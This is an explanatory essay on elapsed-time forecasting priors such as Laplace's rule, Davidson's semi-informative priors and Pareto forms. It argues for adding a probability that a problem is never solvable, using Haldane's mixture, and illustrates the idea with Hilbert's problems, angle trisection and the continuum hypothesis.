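# Allowing for problems that may never be solved in forecasts based on elapsed time

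## Forecasting from elapsed time, and why the standard formulas rule out "never"

Some forecasts of when researchers will solve a problem are based on little more than how long they have already tried. Forecasters have used this method for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and it applies equally to fusion power or an open conjecture in mathematics. It suits problems where nobody knows what fraction of the work has been done.

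Suppose people have worked on a problem for 25 years without solving it. Those 25 years make it less likely that the problem was easy, so they lower the chance of a solution next year. How much they lower it depends on what it was reasonable to believe before work began. That earlier belief is the prior, which here is a probability distribution over the year in which the solution arrives. A prior based mainly on how long the problem has been open is an elapsed-time prior. The usual elapsed-time priors give usable forecasts of when the problem will be solved, but they all make eventual success certain from the start, as long as work continues.

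### Survival and hazard

The survival function S(n) is the probability that the problem is still open after n years of work. The hazard rate is the chance of a solution in the next year, given that the problem is still open. The hazard in year n + 1 is 1 − S(n+1)/S(n), and S(n) is the product of 1 minus the hazard for each of the first n years. If the hazard is 10% in the first year and 5% in the second, S(2) is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855.

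Both ideas are standard in the study of lifespans. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) defines the survival function as S(t) = P(T > t), where T is the age at death, and describes the hazard as the probability that a typical individual now alive will soon die. The hazard rises with age in humans but is nearly constant in naked mole rats. Forecasters usually want a falling hazard for research problems, since each year without a solution is some evidence that the problem is hard. More importantly here, a survival curve for animals has to end at zero because every animal dies, but nothing comparable guarantees that every research problem will be solved.

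### The standard forms

Laplace's rule of succession is the oldest of these formulas. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of N days so far. He assumed a constant but unknown daily chance p and treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For a research problem the years of failure take the place of the sunrises, so after n failed years the chance of success in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the chances of failure gives

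S(n) = 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

After 25 years without a solution, the chance of one in year 26 is 1/27, a little under 4%, and the chance of one within the next 25 years is 49%.

Laplace's rule starts from a first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of work succeeds, of one half. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forecast of AGI for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, pointed out that this implies a 91% chance of success within ten years of starting, or more than 99% if the trials are months instead of years. He kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the starting point. To do this, he replaced the uniform distribution over p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Two numbers fix its shape, the first-trial probability and the number of virtual successes, which sets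 how fast failure lowers the estimated yearly chance. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's method by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, gives an example that starts from a yearly chance of 1/100. A hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

With one virtual success the algebra is short. Let b be the number of virtual failures, so that the first-trial probability is 1/(1 + b). After j − 1 failures the chance that year j also fails is (b + j − 1)/(b + j). In the product over n years nearly everything cancels, which leaves

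S(n) = b/(b + n).

Laplace's rule is the case b = 1. The median wait at the outset is b years, since S(b) = 1/2. After n years of failure, the forecast is the same as a new one that starts with b + n in place of b. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability for AGI, 1/300, corresponds to b = 299. For the 25-year problem, b rises from 299 to 324, which gives a chance of 1/325 for next year and a median further wait of 324 years, compared with 26 years under Laplace's rule.

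The Pareto form starts from a different thought, that a problem of unknown difficulty has no natural timescale. If so, the chance of a solution during the next doubling of the time spent should be the same whether people have spent 20 years or 200. Only a power law behaves this way:

S(t) = (t0/t)^a, for t at or beyond t0,

where t0 is a starting time, often the time people have already spent, and a sets how quickly the tail thins. This is also the mathematics of the "Lindy effect", the idea that the longer a technology or a Broadway show has lasted, the longer it will go on. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), on how long technological emissions from other civilisations might last, derives a power law from the assumption that expected remaining life is proportional to current age. In outline, call the constant of proportionality c. The expected remaining time at age t is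 the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t). Setting this equal to ct and differentiating gives t × S′(t)/S(t) = −(1 + c)/c, and the solution is the Pareto form with a = 1 + 1/c. An expected remaining life equal to current age therefore means a = 2. If it is the median remaining life that equals current age, a = 1.

In AGI forecasting, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen also proposed a Pareto distribution for the time at which it becomes clear how much further progress AGI needs, which comes before AGI itself. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, calls this the "time to taxi", as opposed to the time of take-off.

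The case a = 1 is close to Laplace's rule, and Davidson describes it as the continuous limit of that rule. It also matches the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for predicting how long a thing will last from its present age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* applies Gott's rule to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. The rule gives *Nature* a probability of 1/2 of lasting more than another 123 years, 1/5 of lasting more than another 492 and 1/20 of lasting more than another 2,337. For the 25-year problem, the same probabilities apply to further waits of more than 25, 100 and 475 years. The paper objects that relying on such figures takes a great deal of faith in the durability of human institutions. That objection is fair for a journal, which will surely close one day, but an impossible problem stays open for ever, so for such a problem the rule gives long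 waits too little probability.

The last form has an explicit upper limit. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt supposed that each problem has a difficulty D, such that people solve it once they have spent D resources and not before. When even the order of magnitude of D is unknown, he suggested treating D as log-uniform between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, so that each doubling of effort within the range is equally likely to bring the solution. A graph of the distribution on a logarithmic scale is a flat box. The chance of success before spending z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), and so

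S(z) = ln(y/z)/ln(y/x).

If the resource is time in years and the box runs from 1 to 10,000 years, the chance that a problem is still open after 25 years, S(25), is 65%. A problem that is still open then has a 12% chance of being solved in the next 25 years. Cotton-Barratt offered the box as a rough local approximation and said it is never exactly true.

### Where "never" drops out

The probability that work goes on forever without success is the limit of S(n) as n grows. In 1/(n + 1) and b/(b + n), the numerator is fixed and the denominator grows without bound, so the limit is zero. The Pareto form has the same limit for every positive a, and the log-uniform form reaches zero at y. The table shows each formula applied to a problem still open after 25 years. The parameters are illustrative, except for b = 299.

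| Form | Solved by year 50 | Still open at year 1,000 | Still open at year 1,000,000 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 49% | 2.6% | 0.003% | 0 |
| b/(b + n), b = 299 | 7% | 25% | 0.03% | 0 |
| Pareto, a = 1 | 50% | 2.5% | 0.003% | 0 |
| Pareto, a = 0.5 | 29% | 16% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 10,000 years | 12% | 38% | 0 | 0 |

The forms disagree by a factor of seven about the next 25 years and agree completely in the last column.

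Laplace's rule and its relatives give "never" zero probability because of their prior over p, the yearly chance of success. A task is impossible only if p is exactly 0, and a smooth prior such as the uniform or the beta gives probability to ranges of values but none to any single value, including 0. Any p above 0 guarantees eventual success. Even if p is one in a million, the probability of failure throughout ten million years is only about 0.005%. Putting a separate lump of probability on p = 0 fixes the problem.

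The standard formulas make eventual success certain even though the hazard shrinks towards zero, because it shrinks too slowly. With one virtual success, the hazard in year n is 1/(b + n). The sum of these terms grows without limit, so the product of the yearly chances of failure falls to zero. If the yearly chances of success were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum would be finite and the probability of never succeeding would be 1/2. A falling hazard can therefore leave a real chance of permanent failure, but none of the standard forms has a hazard that falls fast enough.

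The log-uniform form behaves more strangely near its upper limit. Suppose the limit is 10,000 years and people have worked on the problem for 9,000. The formula then makes a solution within the next 1,000 years certain, and the hazard rises as the limit approaches. A forecaster would conclude well before that point that the limit was wrong or that the problem had no solution.

Further years of failure cannot make these formulas allow for "never". The formulas give "never" a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it by a factor that reflects the evidence, so the probability stays at zero. After 10,000 failed years, the formula with b = 299 gives a median further wait of 10,299 years and still puts the probability of eventual success at 100%.

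One might reply that a long enough tail is as good as "never", since nobody plans for the year 1,000,000. The trouble is that lengthening the tail changes the near term as well. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that the problem has no solution could try to express this by giving 20% to "still open after 10,000 years". In the family with one virtual success that requires b = 2,500, and the chance of success in the first 25 years then falls to 1%, against 8% with b = 299. Someone who thinks the problem is either moderately hard or impossible has no value of b that says so. Fewer virtual successes help a little. In Davidson's figures for a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of still having no AGI after 10,000 years of effort is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half of one. By 1.2 million years the 12% has dwindled to 1.1%. (For one virtual success, the last four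 entries in his table, from 150,000 years on, are ten times smaller than his formula gives.)

The virtual success in Laplace's rule assumes that the problem can be solved. If a forecaster divided past successes by past attempts, a problem with no successes would have a zero chance in every future year, so "never" would have a probability of 1 after a single failed year. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, but it then gives "never" a probability of 0 after any number of failures. Epoch AI justifies the addition by supposing that the forecaster knows both outcomes to be possible. That is harmless when forecasting a sunrise, but with a research problem, the forecaster may not know whether success is possible.

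Cotton-Barratt and Davidson both recognised that their own models rule out "never". Cotton-Barratt wrote that a Pareto distribution implies that the problem is certainly solvable, whereas some problems will turn out to be impossible. When a commenter asked how long one should practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before expecting it to work, he agreed that his approach assumes the task is possible, and suggested using it to estimate the chance of success given that assumption. Davidson wrote that all his priors up to that point implied that AGI would arrive eventually if research inputs kept growing without limit. He then tested the effect of giving some weight to AGI being impossible.

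Their methods of choosing parameters also suggest that the formulas apply to solvable problems. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate the Pareto exponent from a broad class of problems that people had solved, and Davidson drew his first-trial probability partly from a reference class of "ambitious but feasible" technologies. Numbers from such sources describe how long solvable problems take. S(n) is therefore best read as the probability that a *solvable* problem is still unsolved after n years, which leaves open how likely the problem is to be solvable.

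That second probability matters for AI alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, because several authors claim to have proved alignment impossible in some form. If a forecast starts with the probability of "never" at zero, even a sound proof could not raise it.

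## What it can mean for a problem never to be solved

Before giving "never" a probability, a forecaster has to decide which outcomes it covers. People use the word both for problems that have no solution and for those that everyone will give up on. These cases call for different treatment because more work could still solve an abandoned problem.

### Five ways for a problem to stay open

A problem can go without a solution for ever in five ways:

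- The task is impossible and somebody proves it. The ancient Greeks, for instance, proved that no fraction equals the square root of 2.
- The question is independent of the accepted axioms, which means that nobody can prove or refute the claim from them. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is the best-known example.
- The task is impossible, but nobody ever proves it. Nobody can point to a confirmed example, although mathematicians can show that, for any given set of axioms, some impossible tasks have no proof of impossibility.
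- The task is possible, but people stop working on it or the solution is beyond anyone's reach. Chess has a definite result under perfect play, and a search through every possible game would find it, but no computer could finish the search.
- The question lapses, because some other event ends the need for an answer or the search for one. A lasting worldwide ban on advanced AI would do this to much of alignment research.

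The probability of never, q, is the probability before any attempt that the problem as specified has no solution. It covers impossible tasks, whether or not they have been proved impossible, and independent questions. Extra effort makes no difference in these cases because there is nothing to find. The forecaster has to estimate the chances of abandonment and lapse separately, because they depend on funding, interest and outside events.

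Including the chance that work stops in q can mislead a new funder. Suppose a forecaster gives a problem a 20% chance of having no solution and uses b/(b + n), with b = 299, for the chance that a solvable problem is still unsolved after n years of work. Suppose also that funding ends for good after 100 years. At the start, the chance that the problem is solvable but will still be unsolved when funding ends is 0.8 × 299/399, or 60%. Adding the 20% gives an 80% chance that nobody ever solves it. Someone who entered the whole 80% as q would tell a new funder that the problem is probably hopeless, even though 60 of those 80 percentage points come from the decision to stop funding.

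Outside events, such as governments agreeing on a ban, can matter just as much. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 63% chance of happening within a century. But failed years of research are evidence about whether a problem has a solution, and hardly any evidence about whether governments will agree on a ban. If q included the chance of a ban, every failed year would wrongly make a ban look more likely.

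The five outcomes can overlap. People may lose interest in a problem that was impossible all along, so it helps to ask first whether a solution exists and then, if it does, whether anyone will reach it. Whether a problem is "impossible" or "beyond reach" also depends on how it is worded. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI systems cannot do, includes "intractability", where limits on memory or computing power prevent anyone from reaching a solution efficiently. Such a limit belongs in q if it is part of the problem as specified, and otherwise shows up as a very low hazard rate. A forecaster can choose either treatment but should not count the same limit twice.

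### Solved and resolved

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems for the coming century. In *Mathematical Problems*, the lecture that introduced them, Hilbert (1900) said that it must be possible to settle every definite mathematical problem exactly, either by answering it or by proving that it has no solution. He said that in mathematics "there is no *ignorabimus*" (Latin for "we shall not know"), and called this a conviction that every mathematician shared but nobody had proved.

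His two kinds of settlement need separate names in a forecast. A problem is solved when someone finds the thing sought, and resolved when someone either finds it or shows that it does not exist. An impossible task therefore never has a date of solution, and it has a date of resolution only if someone proves that it is impossible.

People working on a conjecture may want a proof of it, or just to know whether it is true. Hilbert's third problem is whether, given any two flat-faced solids of equal volume, such as a cube and a pyramid, one can always be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into the other. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026), a review of where all of Hilbert's 23 problems stand, recounts that his student Max Dehn found a counterexample in 1900, before the written version of Hilbert's lecture had appeared. The counterexample meant that anyone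 looking for a cutting method that always works could not succeed, but it completely answered the question of whether such a method exists.

Disproving a conjecture resolves it, so q, the probability that a problem is never solved, depends on whether a disproof counts as a solution. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a conjecture has a 30% chance of being false and a 5% chance of being independent of the accepted axioms. For the task "prove the conjecture", q is 35%. For "prove or disprove it", q is 5%, because a counterexample would count as success.

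Fermat's Last Theorem shows the same thing in reverse. Brcic and Yampolskiy count it among impossibility theorems because it rules out positive whole numbers x, y and z with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n above 2. No search for such numbers could ever have succeeded, but Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that none exist.

### Trisecting an angle

The classical task is to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Greek geometers were attempting it by the fifth century BC. *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?* (Lützen, 2009) reports that most mathematicians since Pappus, in late antiquity, had believed it impossible, but that nobody before René Descartes suggested that this was something to prove. Pierre Wantzel, an engineering student in Paris, published a proof of impossibility in 1837.

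The proof turns geometry into algebra. Straight lines and circles meet at points whose coordinates come from equations of degree one or two, so every length that a straightedge and compass can produce comes from a chain of quadratic equations. Wantzel argued that such a length must be a root of an irreducible polynomial whose degree is a power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8. (An irreducible polynomial is one that does not factor into polynomials of lower degree with rational coefficients.)

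Now take an angle of 120°, which is easy to construct. Trisecting it would produce an angle of 40°, and with it the length x = 2 cos 40°. The formula for the cosine of a tripled angle gives

x³ − 3x + 1 = 0.

A cubic of this kind factors only if it has a rational root. The only possible rational roots are 1 and −1, and neither is a root. The polynomial is therefore irreducible, and its degree is 3, which is not a power of two. So nobody can trisect 120° with these tools, and no method that uses them can work for every angle.

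For about 1,500 years, between Pappus and Wantzel, nobody could distinguish trisection from an impossible task that is never proved impossible. People learned from Wantzel's proof that no construction exists, but their chances of finding one had always been zero. So q covers impossible tasks whether or not a proof exists.

The date of resolution is not clearly 1837. Descartes offered a geometric argument for impossibility in 1637, and the historian Jean Étienne Montucla claimed a proof in 1754. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss stated, without proof, a result about regular polygons that implies the impossibility. Wantzel's 1837 proof had a gap, which Julius Petersen's version filled in 1877. The date could therefore fall anywhere from 1637 to 1877, depending on whether the forecaster requires an argument, a published proof or a complete proof.

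Hardly anyone noticed Wantzel's paper for a century. Lützen attributes this mainly to an older view of mathematics, in which solving a problem meant constructing something. On that view, Wantzel had shown only that looking for a construction was pointless. The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel, working on equations of the fifth degree, proposed that before trying to find a solution, one should ask whether it exists, a question that a proof of impossibility can answer.

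### The continuum hypothesis

Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired one to one. In the 1870s Georg Cantor showed that the whole numbers cannot be paired with the real numbers, which are all the points on a continuous line, so infinite sets come in more than one size. The continuum hypothesis, which Hilbert put first on his list, is the claim that no infinite set of real numbers has a size between those two.

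Most mathematicians work from a set of axioms known as ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* explains why the hypothesis can't be proved or refuted from these axioms. In 1938 Kurt Gödel described a restricted universe of sets that obeys ZFC and in which the hypothesis is true, so nobody can refute it from ZFC. In 1963 Paul Cohen found a way to enlarge a universe of sets so that ZFC still holds and the hypothesis is false, so nobody can prove it from ZFC either. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent (free of contradictions).

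The task "prove or refute the continuum hypothesis from ZFC" was resolved in 1963, when it was shown to be impossible if ZFC is consistent. Whether the hypothesis itself is still an open question is disputed. Pluralists, Cohen among them, hold that the question has no answer because the hypothesis is independent of ZFC, and that mathematicians may add either it or its negation to their axioms without one choice being the correct one. Non-pluralists, Gödel among them, hold that ZFC is merely incomplete and that mathematicians should look for further axioms that they have good reason to accept.

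Gödel suggested "large cardinal" axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Over the next 30 years set theorists used them to settle many questions that ZFC leaves open. But Azriel Levy, Robert Solovay and others showed that the standard large cardinal axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis. Researchers have since turned to other kinds of axiom, and the Simons Foundation gives the problem's status as "It's complicated".

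A forecaster who allows new axioms has a harder task than one who sticks to ZFC. A non-pluralist could reasonably put q well below 1, but a convinced pluralist would put it at 1, because in their view there is no correct answer to find. If set theorists adopted an axiom in 2060 that implied the hypothesis is false, the non-pluralist might count this as a solution, while the pluralist would see only a change of convention. Because the two forecasters disagree about what counts as success, waiting will not show which of them was right. They could avoid this by forecasting an observable event, such as most set theorists accepting an axiom that decides the hypothesis.

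### Hilbert's tenth problem

Hilbert's tenth problem concerns polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, known as Diophantine equations. Some, such as x² + y² = 5, have whole-number solutions (here, x = 1 and y = 2), while others, such as x² + y² = 3, have none. Hilbert asked mathematicians to devise a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a whole-number solution. He worded the problem as if such a process existed.

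The process Hilbert asked for, one that decides whether any given equation has a solution, does not exist. *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (Sun, 2026) credits the proof to Yuri Matiyasevich in 1970, building on work that Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson published in 1961. In outline, they showed how to turn any computer program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops. A process for deciding equations would then also decide which programs stop, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no process can do that. Nobody will ever find what Hilbert asked for, so the problem is resolved but not solved. Particular equations may still be easy, because the theorem rules out only a single process that works for all of them.

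Matiyasevich's theorem also implies that, for any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some tasks are impossible but cannot be proved impossible from those axioms. Suppose instead that the axioms proved, for every equation without a solution, that it has none. A computer could then decide whether any given equation has a solution by alternating between searching for a solution and searching for a proof that none exists. One of the searches would always succeed, so this would be the process that Hilbert wanted. The theorem rules out such a process, so some equation has no solution and also no proof, from those axioms, that it has none. People looking for a solution to it would never find one, and could prove that none exists only by accepting stronger axioms.

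Whether there is a process for deciding if an equation has a solution can depend on the kind of number allowed. Alfred Tarski discovered one for the real numbers. *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (2024) proves that there is none for any infinite number system built from finitely many starting elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication. That result does not cover the rational numbers, or fractions, because no finite set of starting elements generates them all. Sun reports that OpenAI released a preprint in 2026 with a proof that no process exists for them either, and shows that this holds even for equations with 48 unknowns. Sun's argument uses results from the preprint, so it is not an independent check. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) studies three systems that extend the rational numbers with square roots, and leaves the general case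 as a conjecture.

Whether the rational version counts as resolved depends on how much checking the forecaster requires. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed 372 claimed results that OpenAI published in October 2026, and found that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems, and a correct proof about a slightly different problem does not resolve the one in the forecast.

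### Fixing the specification and the tools

Whether a problem is impossible to solve depends on what the task requires and which tools are permitted. Hilbert wrote of proving a solution impossible "under the given hypotheses, or in the sense contemplated", and that qualification matters for trisecting angles. *Unsolvable Problems* (2001), an article for mathematics teachers, describes how Hippias of Elis trisected angles exactly in the fifth century BC by using a special curve called the quadratrix. Angles can also be trisected by putting two marks on the straightedge, a construction that historians attribute to Archimedes.

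Take an acute angle with its corner at O, and draw a circle around O that cuts the two arms at A and B. Extend AO beyond O, and make two marks on a ruler, one radius apart. Slide the ruler until it passes through B with one mark on the circle at C, the other on the extended line at D, and C between D and B. The angle at D is exactly a third of the angle AOB.

To see why, call the angle at D α. CD and CO are both one radius, so the angle at O in triangle DCO is also α. Angle OCB lies outside that triangle, so it equals the sum of the two opposite angles, 2α. Since OC and OB are equal, the angle at B is also 2α. Angle AOB lies outside triangle DOB, so it equals α + 2α = 3α. Larger angles reduce to this case, because a right angle is easy to trisect.

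The Math Doctors' *Frequently Questioned Answers* describes what is impossible as "a specific task using specific methods". A forecaster in Pappus's day should have put q close to 1 for trisection with compass and straightedge, and at 0 for trisection with a quadratrix, since Hippias had already done it. With compass and straightedge, only exact trisection is impossible, because repeated bisection can produce a quarter of the angle plus a sixteenth plus a sixty-fourth and so on, which gets arbitrarily close to a third.

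Outside mathematics, impossibility also depends on the laws of nature. Hilbert's example was the perpetual motion machine. After inventors had repeatedly failed to build one, physicists asked what relations between natural forces would make it impossible. That led them to the conservation of energy, which explained the failures. As with a mathematical proof, an argument from physics may be incorrect or may not address the intended problem, but the law it relies on may also have exceptions. So q for a perpetual motion machine should be very close to 1 but not equal to it.

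Some problems are worded too loosely to be given any q. The Simons Foundation labels Hilbert's fourth problem "Too vague", and his 23rd, the further development of one branch of calculus, has no defined endpoint. The alignment problem also needs precise wording. Making a system "reliably" pursue what its developers intend could mean that it never fails on any possible input, or that it fails less often than some stated rate. The problem could also require developers to align any system whatever, or let them choose a design that is easier to align. Each combination is a different problem with its own q. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that an impossibility theorem applies to a problem only as the claim describes it, and that some of the theorems they surveyed have implicit assumptions that limit their use.

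The forecaster therefore has to write down the problem's specification and the permitted tools before choosing q, and then keep to them, because changing them later also changes which past years count as failures. For example, two thousand years of failing to trisect an arbitrary angle with straightedge and compass were no evidence about whether it could be done with a marked ruler.

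## Assigning a probability to "never" and updating it on years of failure

Philosophers met the same difficulty with Laplace's rule long before anyone forecast AGI, when they asked how far observations can support a law without exceptions, such as "all ravens are black". The rule gives every such law a probability of zero, however many black ravens people have seen. "Every attempt to solve this problem fails" is also a law without exceptions, with failed years in place of black ravens, so the remedy for laws also works for research problems.

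### Laws without exceptions

Suppose an urn holds N balls, each black or white, and every possible number of black balls from 0 to N is equally likely. Somebody draws m balls without putting any back, and all of them are black. The chance that the next ball is black is then (m + 1)/(m + 2), as in Laplace's rule, whatever the size of the urn. The chance that all N balls are black is

(m + 1)/(N + 1).

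If all compositions of an urn of N balls are equally likely, the chance that the first m draws are all black is 1/(m + 1), and the chance that all N balls are black is 1/(N + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the whole urn is black after m black draws, (m + 1)/(N + 1). After 25 black draws from an urn of 1,000, this is 26/1,001, or 2.6%. Laplace's rule gives the same chance that a problem open for 25 years will still be open at year 1,000. As N grows without limit, the chance that the whole urn is black falls to zero.

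*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the urn calculation back to two Swiss mathematicians in 1799, but the English philosopher C. D. Broad made the most influential use of it. In *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability* (1918), Broad argued that no known principle of probability justifies people's confidence in well-established inductions unless they add a premise about the physical world. He thought it extremely difficult to find a premise that was both plausible and more than a tautology.

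Broad (1920) summed up that paper in a sequel, *The Relation Between Induction and Probability*, writing that the usual assumptions do not support strong belief even in a prediction a few steps ahead. After 25 black balls, the chance that the next three are black is 26/29, or about 90%, so the urn arithmetic alone does not support his claim. But Broad also questioned whether observing nature is like drawing from an urn, because people see only the ravens near them. The same doubt applies to research, because people usually try the most promising ideas first.

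Some mathematicians accepted a probability of zero. Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1838 that no finite experience gives any probability to the claim that the future will match the past for all time. Zabell calls this "stonewalling" and illustrates the problem with it: after 5,000 years of daily sunrises, Laplace's rule gives only a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years. For research problems, stonewalling would mean that no amount of failure could support the idea that a problem has no solution. Geometers who reasoned this way during two thousand years of failed attempts to trisect angles with compass and straightedge would have wrongly ruled out that the task was impossible.

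Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys replied to Broad in their 1919 paper *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*. They agreed that no law without exceptions can gain a reasonable probability "from experience alone", but they rejected the assumption that every composition of the urn is equally likely. Similar things tend to occur together, so an urn of a single colour is more likely than that assumption implies. Background knowledge also affects the probabilities. Green balls are rare, so a bag is much less likely to hold only green balls than to hold none.

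Equal probabilities give an urn of a million balls about one chance in a million of being all black before anyone draws a ball, so that law remains improbable after 25 draws. The remedy is to give the law a positive initial probability that does not shrink as the number of instances grows. Zabell finds this remedy in the 1919 paper. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit it to the three papers Wrinch and Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. That seems fairer, because the 1919 paper argues for extra weight on the extremes without specifying an amount.

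Zabell defends giving the law a positive prior probability against the objection that this begs the question. He argues that a prior of zero also takes a position, because it treats the law as certainly false. The economist Francis Edgeworth, reviewing a book on probability by John Maynard Keynes, wrote that the initial probability must come from "some other source than the instances examined". For a research problem, q therefore cannot come from the failed years.

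### The mixture

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this idea into a formula in 1932. He assigned part of the probability to a chance of exactly zero and spread the rest over the positive chances. For a research problem, the part assigned to zero is q, the probability that the problem has no solution.

A problem can still be open after n years in two ways. With probability q it has no solution, and then it is certain to be open. With probability 1 − q it has a solution, and then the chance that nobody has found it is S(n). Adding the two gives

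P(open after n years) = q + (1 − q)S(n).

As n grows, S(n) falls to zero and the total falls to q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a problem still open after n years has no solution is the first term's share of the total:

q_n = q/(q + (1 − q)S(n)).

Medical statisticians use the same mixture when some patients will never relapse, and call it a cure model. With Laplace's rule, S(n) is 1/(n + 1) and the formula becomes (n + 1)q/(nq + 1), which Etz and Wagenmakers quote from Haldane's paper.

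The update is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of "never" divided by the probability that a solution exists:

q_n/(1 − q_n) = q/(1 − q) × 1/S(n).

Etz and Wagenmakers credit the odds form of Bayes' rule to a 1921 paper by Wrinch and Jeffreys. Each failed year multiplies the odds of "never" by 1/(1 − hazard), where the hazard is the chance that a solvable problem would have been solved that year. A year of failure multiplies the odds by 1.11 if that chance was 10%, but by only 1.01 if it was 1%. Failure is therefore strong evidence that a problem will never be solved only if a solvable problem would probably have been solved in that time.

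With one virtual success, the multiplier after n years is

1/S(n) = 1 + n/b.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) derives the same expression for a general law. The odds of "never" double after b failed years. Raising q from 10% to 50% means multiplying the odds by nine, which takes 8b years. That is 8 years under Laplace's rule, 792 years with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and 2,392 years with 1/300.

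In all the standard forms, S(n) tends to zero as n grows, so q_n approaches 1 from any positive starting value, however small, as Haldane noted. But q_n reaches 1 only if S(n) reaches zero. Under Laplace's rule and its relatives, S(n) stays above zero after any finite run of failures, so no such run makes a forecaster certain that a problem is impossible.

The update depends only on q and S(n), so attempts don't have to be independent or resemble random draws, provided that S(n) correctly describes how long solvable problems take. This partly answers Broad's worry about urns, although the difficulty now lies in choosing S(n). A forecaster can also combine q with any of the standard forms. For example, the log-uniform form with limits of 1 and 10,000 years, used on its own, makes a solution certain by year 10,000. If q is 10%, the probability of "never" rises to 15% after 25 failed years (q_25)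 and to 91% after 9,000, which leaves a 9% chance of a solution in the last 1,000 years.

Failed years have two effects on the chance of success next year. They raise q_n, and they also lower the hazard of the problem if it is solvable. The chance of a solution in year n + 1 is 1 − q_n times that hazard, which under Laplace's rule comes to

(1 − q)/((n + 2)(nq + 1)).

Haldane's printed version has 1 in the numerator instead of 1 − q. Wagenmakers and colleagues think this is probably a misprint, and show that it must be wrong by setting q to 1, when the chance of success should be zero. For large n, the correct expression shrinks like 1/n², whereas the chance under Laplace's rule alone shrinks like 1/n. The yearly chances from the correct expression therefore have a finite sum, so the probability of never succeeding stays above zero.

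The difference between the two rules grows with the length of the forecast. Wagenmakers and colleagues give an example with even initial odds and ten confirmed instances of a law. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next 11 instances will also conform, and Haldane's gives 96%. Under Haldane's rule, a problem that began with even odds of being impossible and has stayed open for ten years also has a 96% chance of still being open 11 years later.

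The lump of probability, q, has to be the probability that no solution exists, which rules out even one success. Defining it as the probability that the long-run fraction of successful attempts is zero would not work, because an endless series of attempts with a single success also has a long-run success rate of zero, even though that success solves the problem.

Haldane's example takes its prior from a count of chromosomes. The primrose *Primula sinensis* has 12 pairs of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes with a probability of 11/12. If they do, half of the seedlings, on average, show a new combination of the two traits. If they share a chromosome, the proportion can be anything from zero to a half. When 160 out of 400 seedlings show a new combination, the probability that the genes lie on different chromosomes falls from 92% to 3%. A research problem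 has no such count to supply a prior, and the nearest substitute is a record of how similar problems turned out.

### The 25-year example

Suppose a forecaster gives a problem a 10% chance of having no solution, and people then work on it for 25 years without success. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that a solvable problem would remain unsolved that long, S(25), is 1/26. The odds of "never" therefore rise from 1/9 to 26/9, and the probability of "never", q_25, is 74%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, b is 99 and S(25) is 99/124, so the odds rise by only a quarter and q_25 is 12%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, q_25 is 11%. The table adds two other starting values.

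| First-trial probability | S(25) | Odds multiplied by | q_25 if q = 1% | q_25 if q = 10% | q_25 if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4% | 26 | 21% | 74% | 96% |
| 1/100 | 80% | 1.25 | 1.2% | 12% | 56% |
| 1/300 | 92% | 1.08 | 1.1% | 11% | 52% |

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 or less, 25 years of failure hardly change the probability that a solution exists, so q_25 stays close to q. The forecast then depends mostly on the choice of q. Failed years matter far more under Laplace's rule, because under that rule a solvable problem would probably be solved within a year or two.

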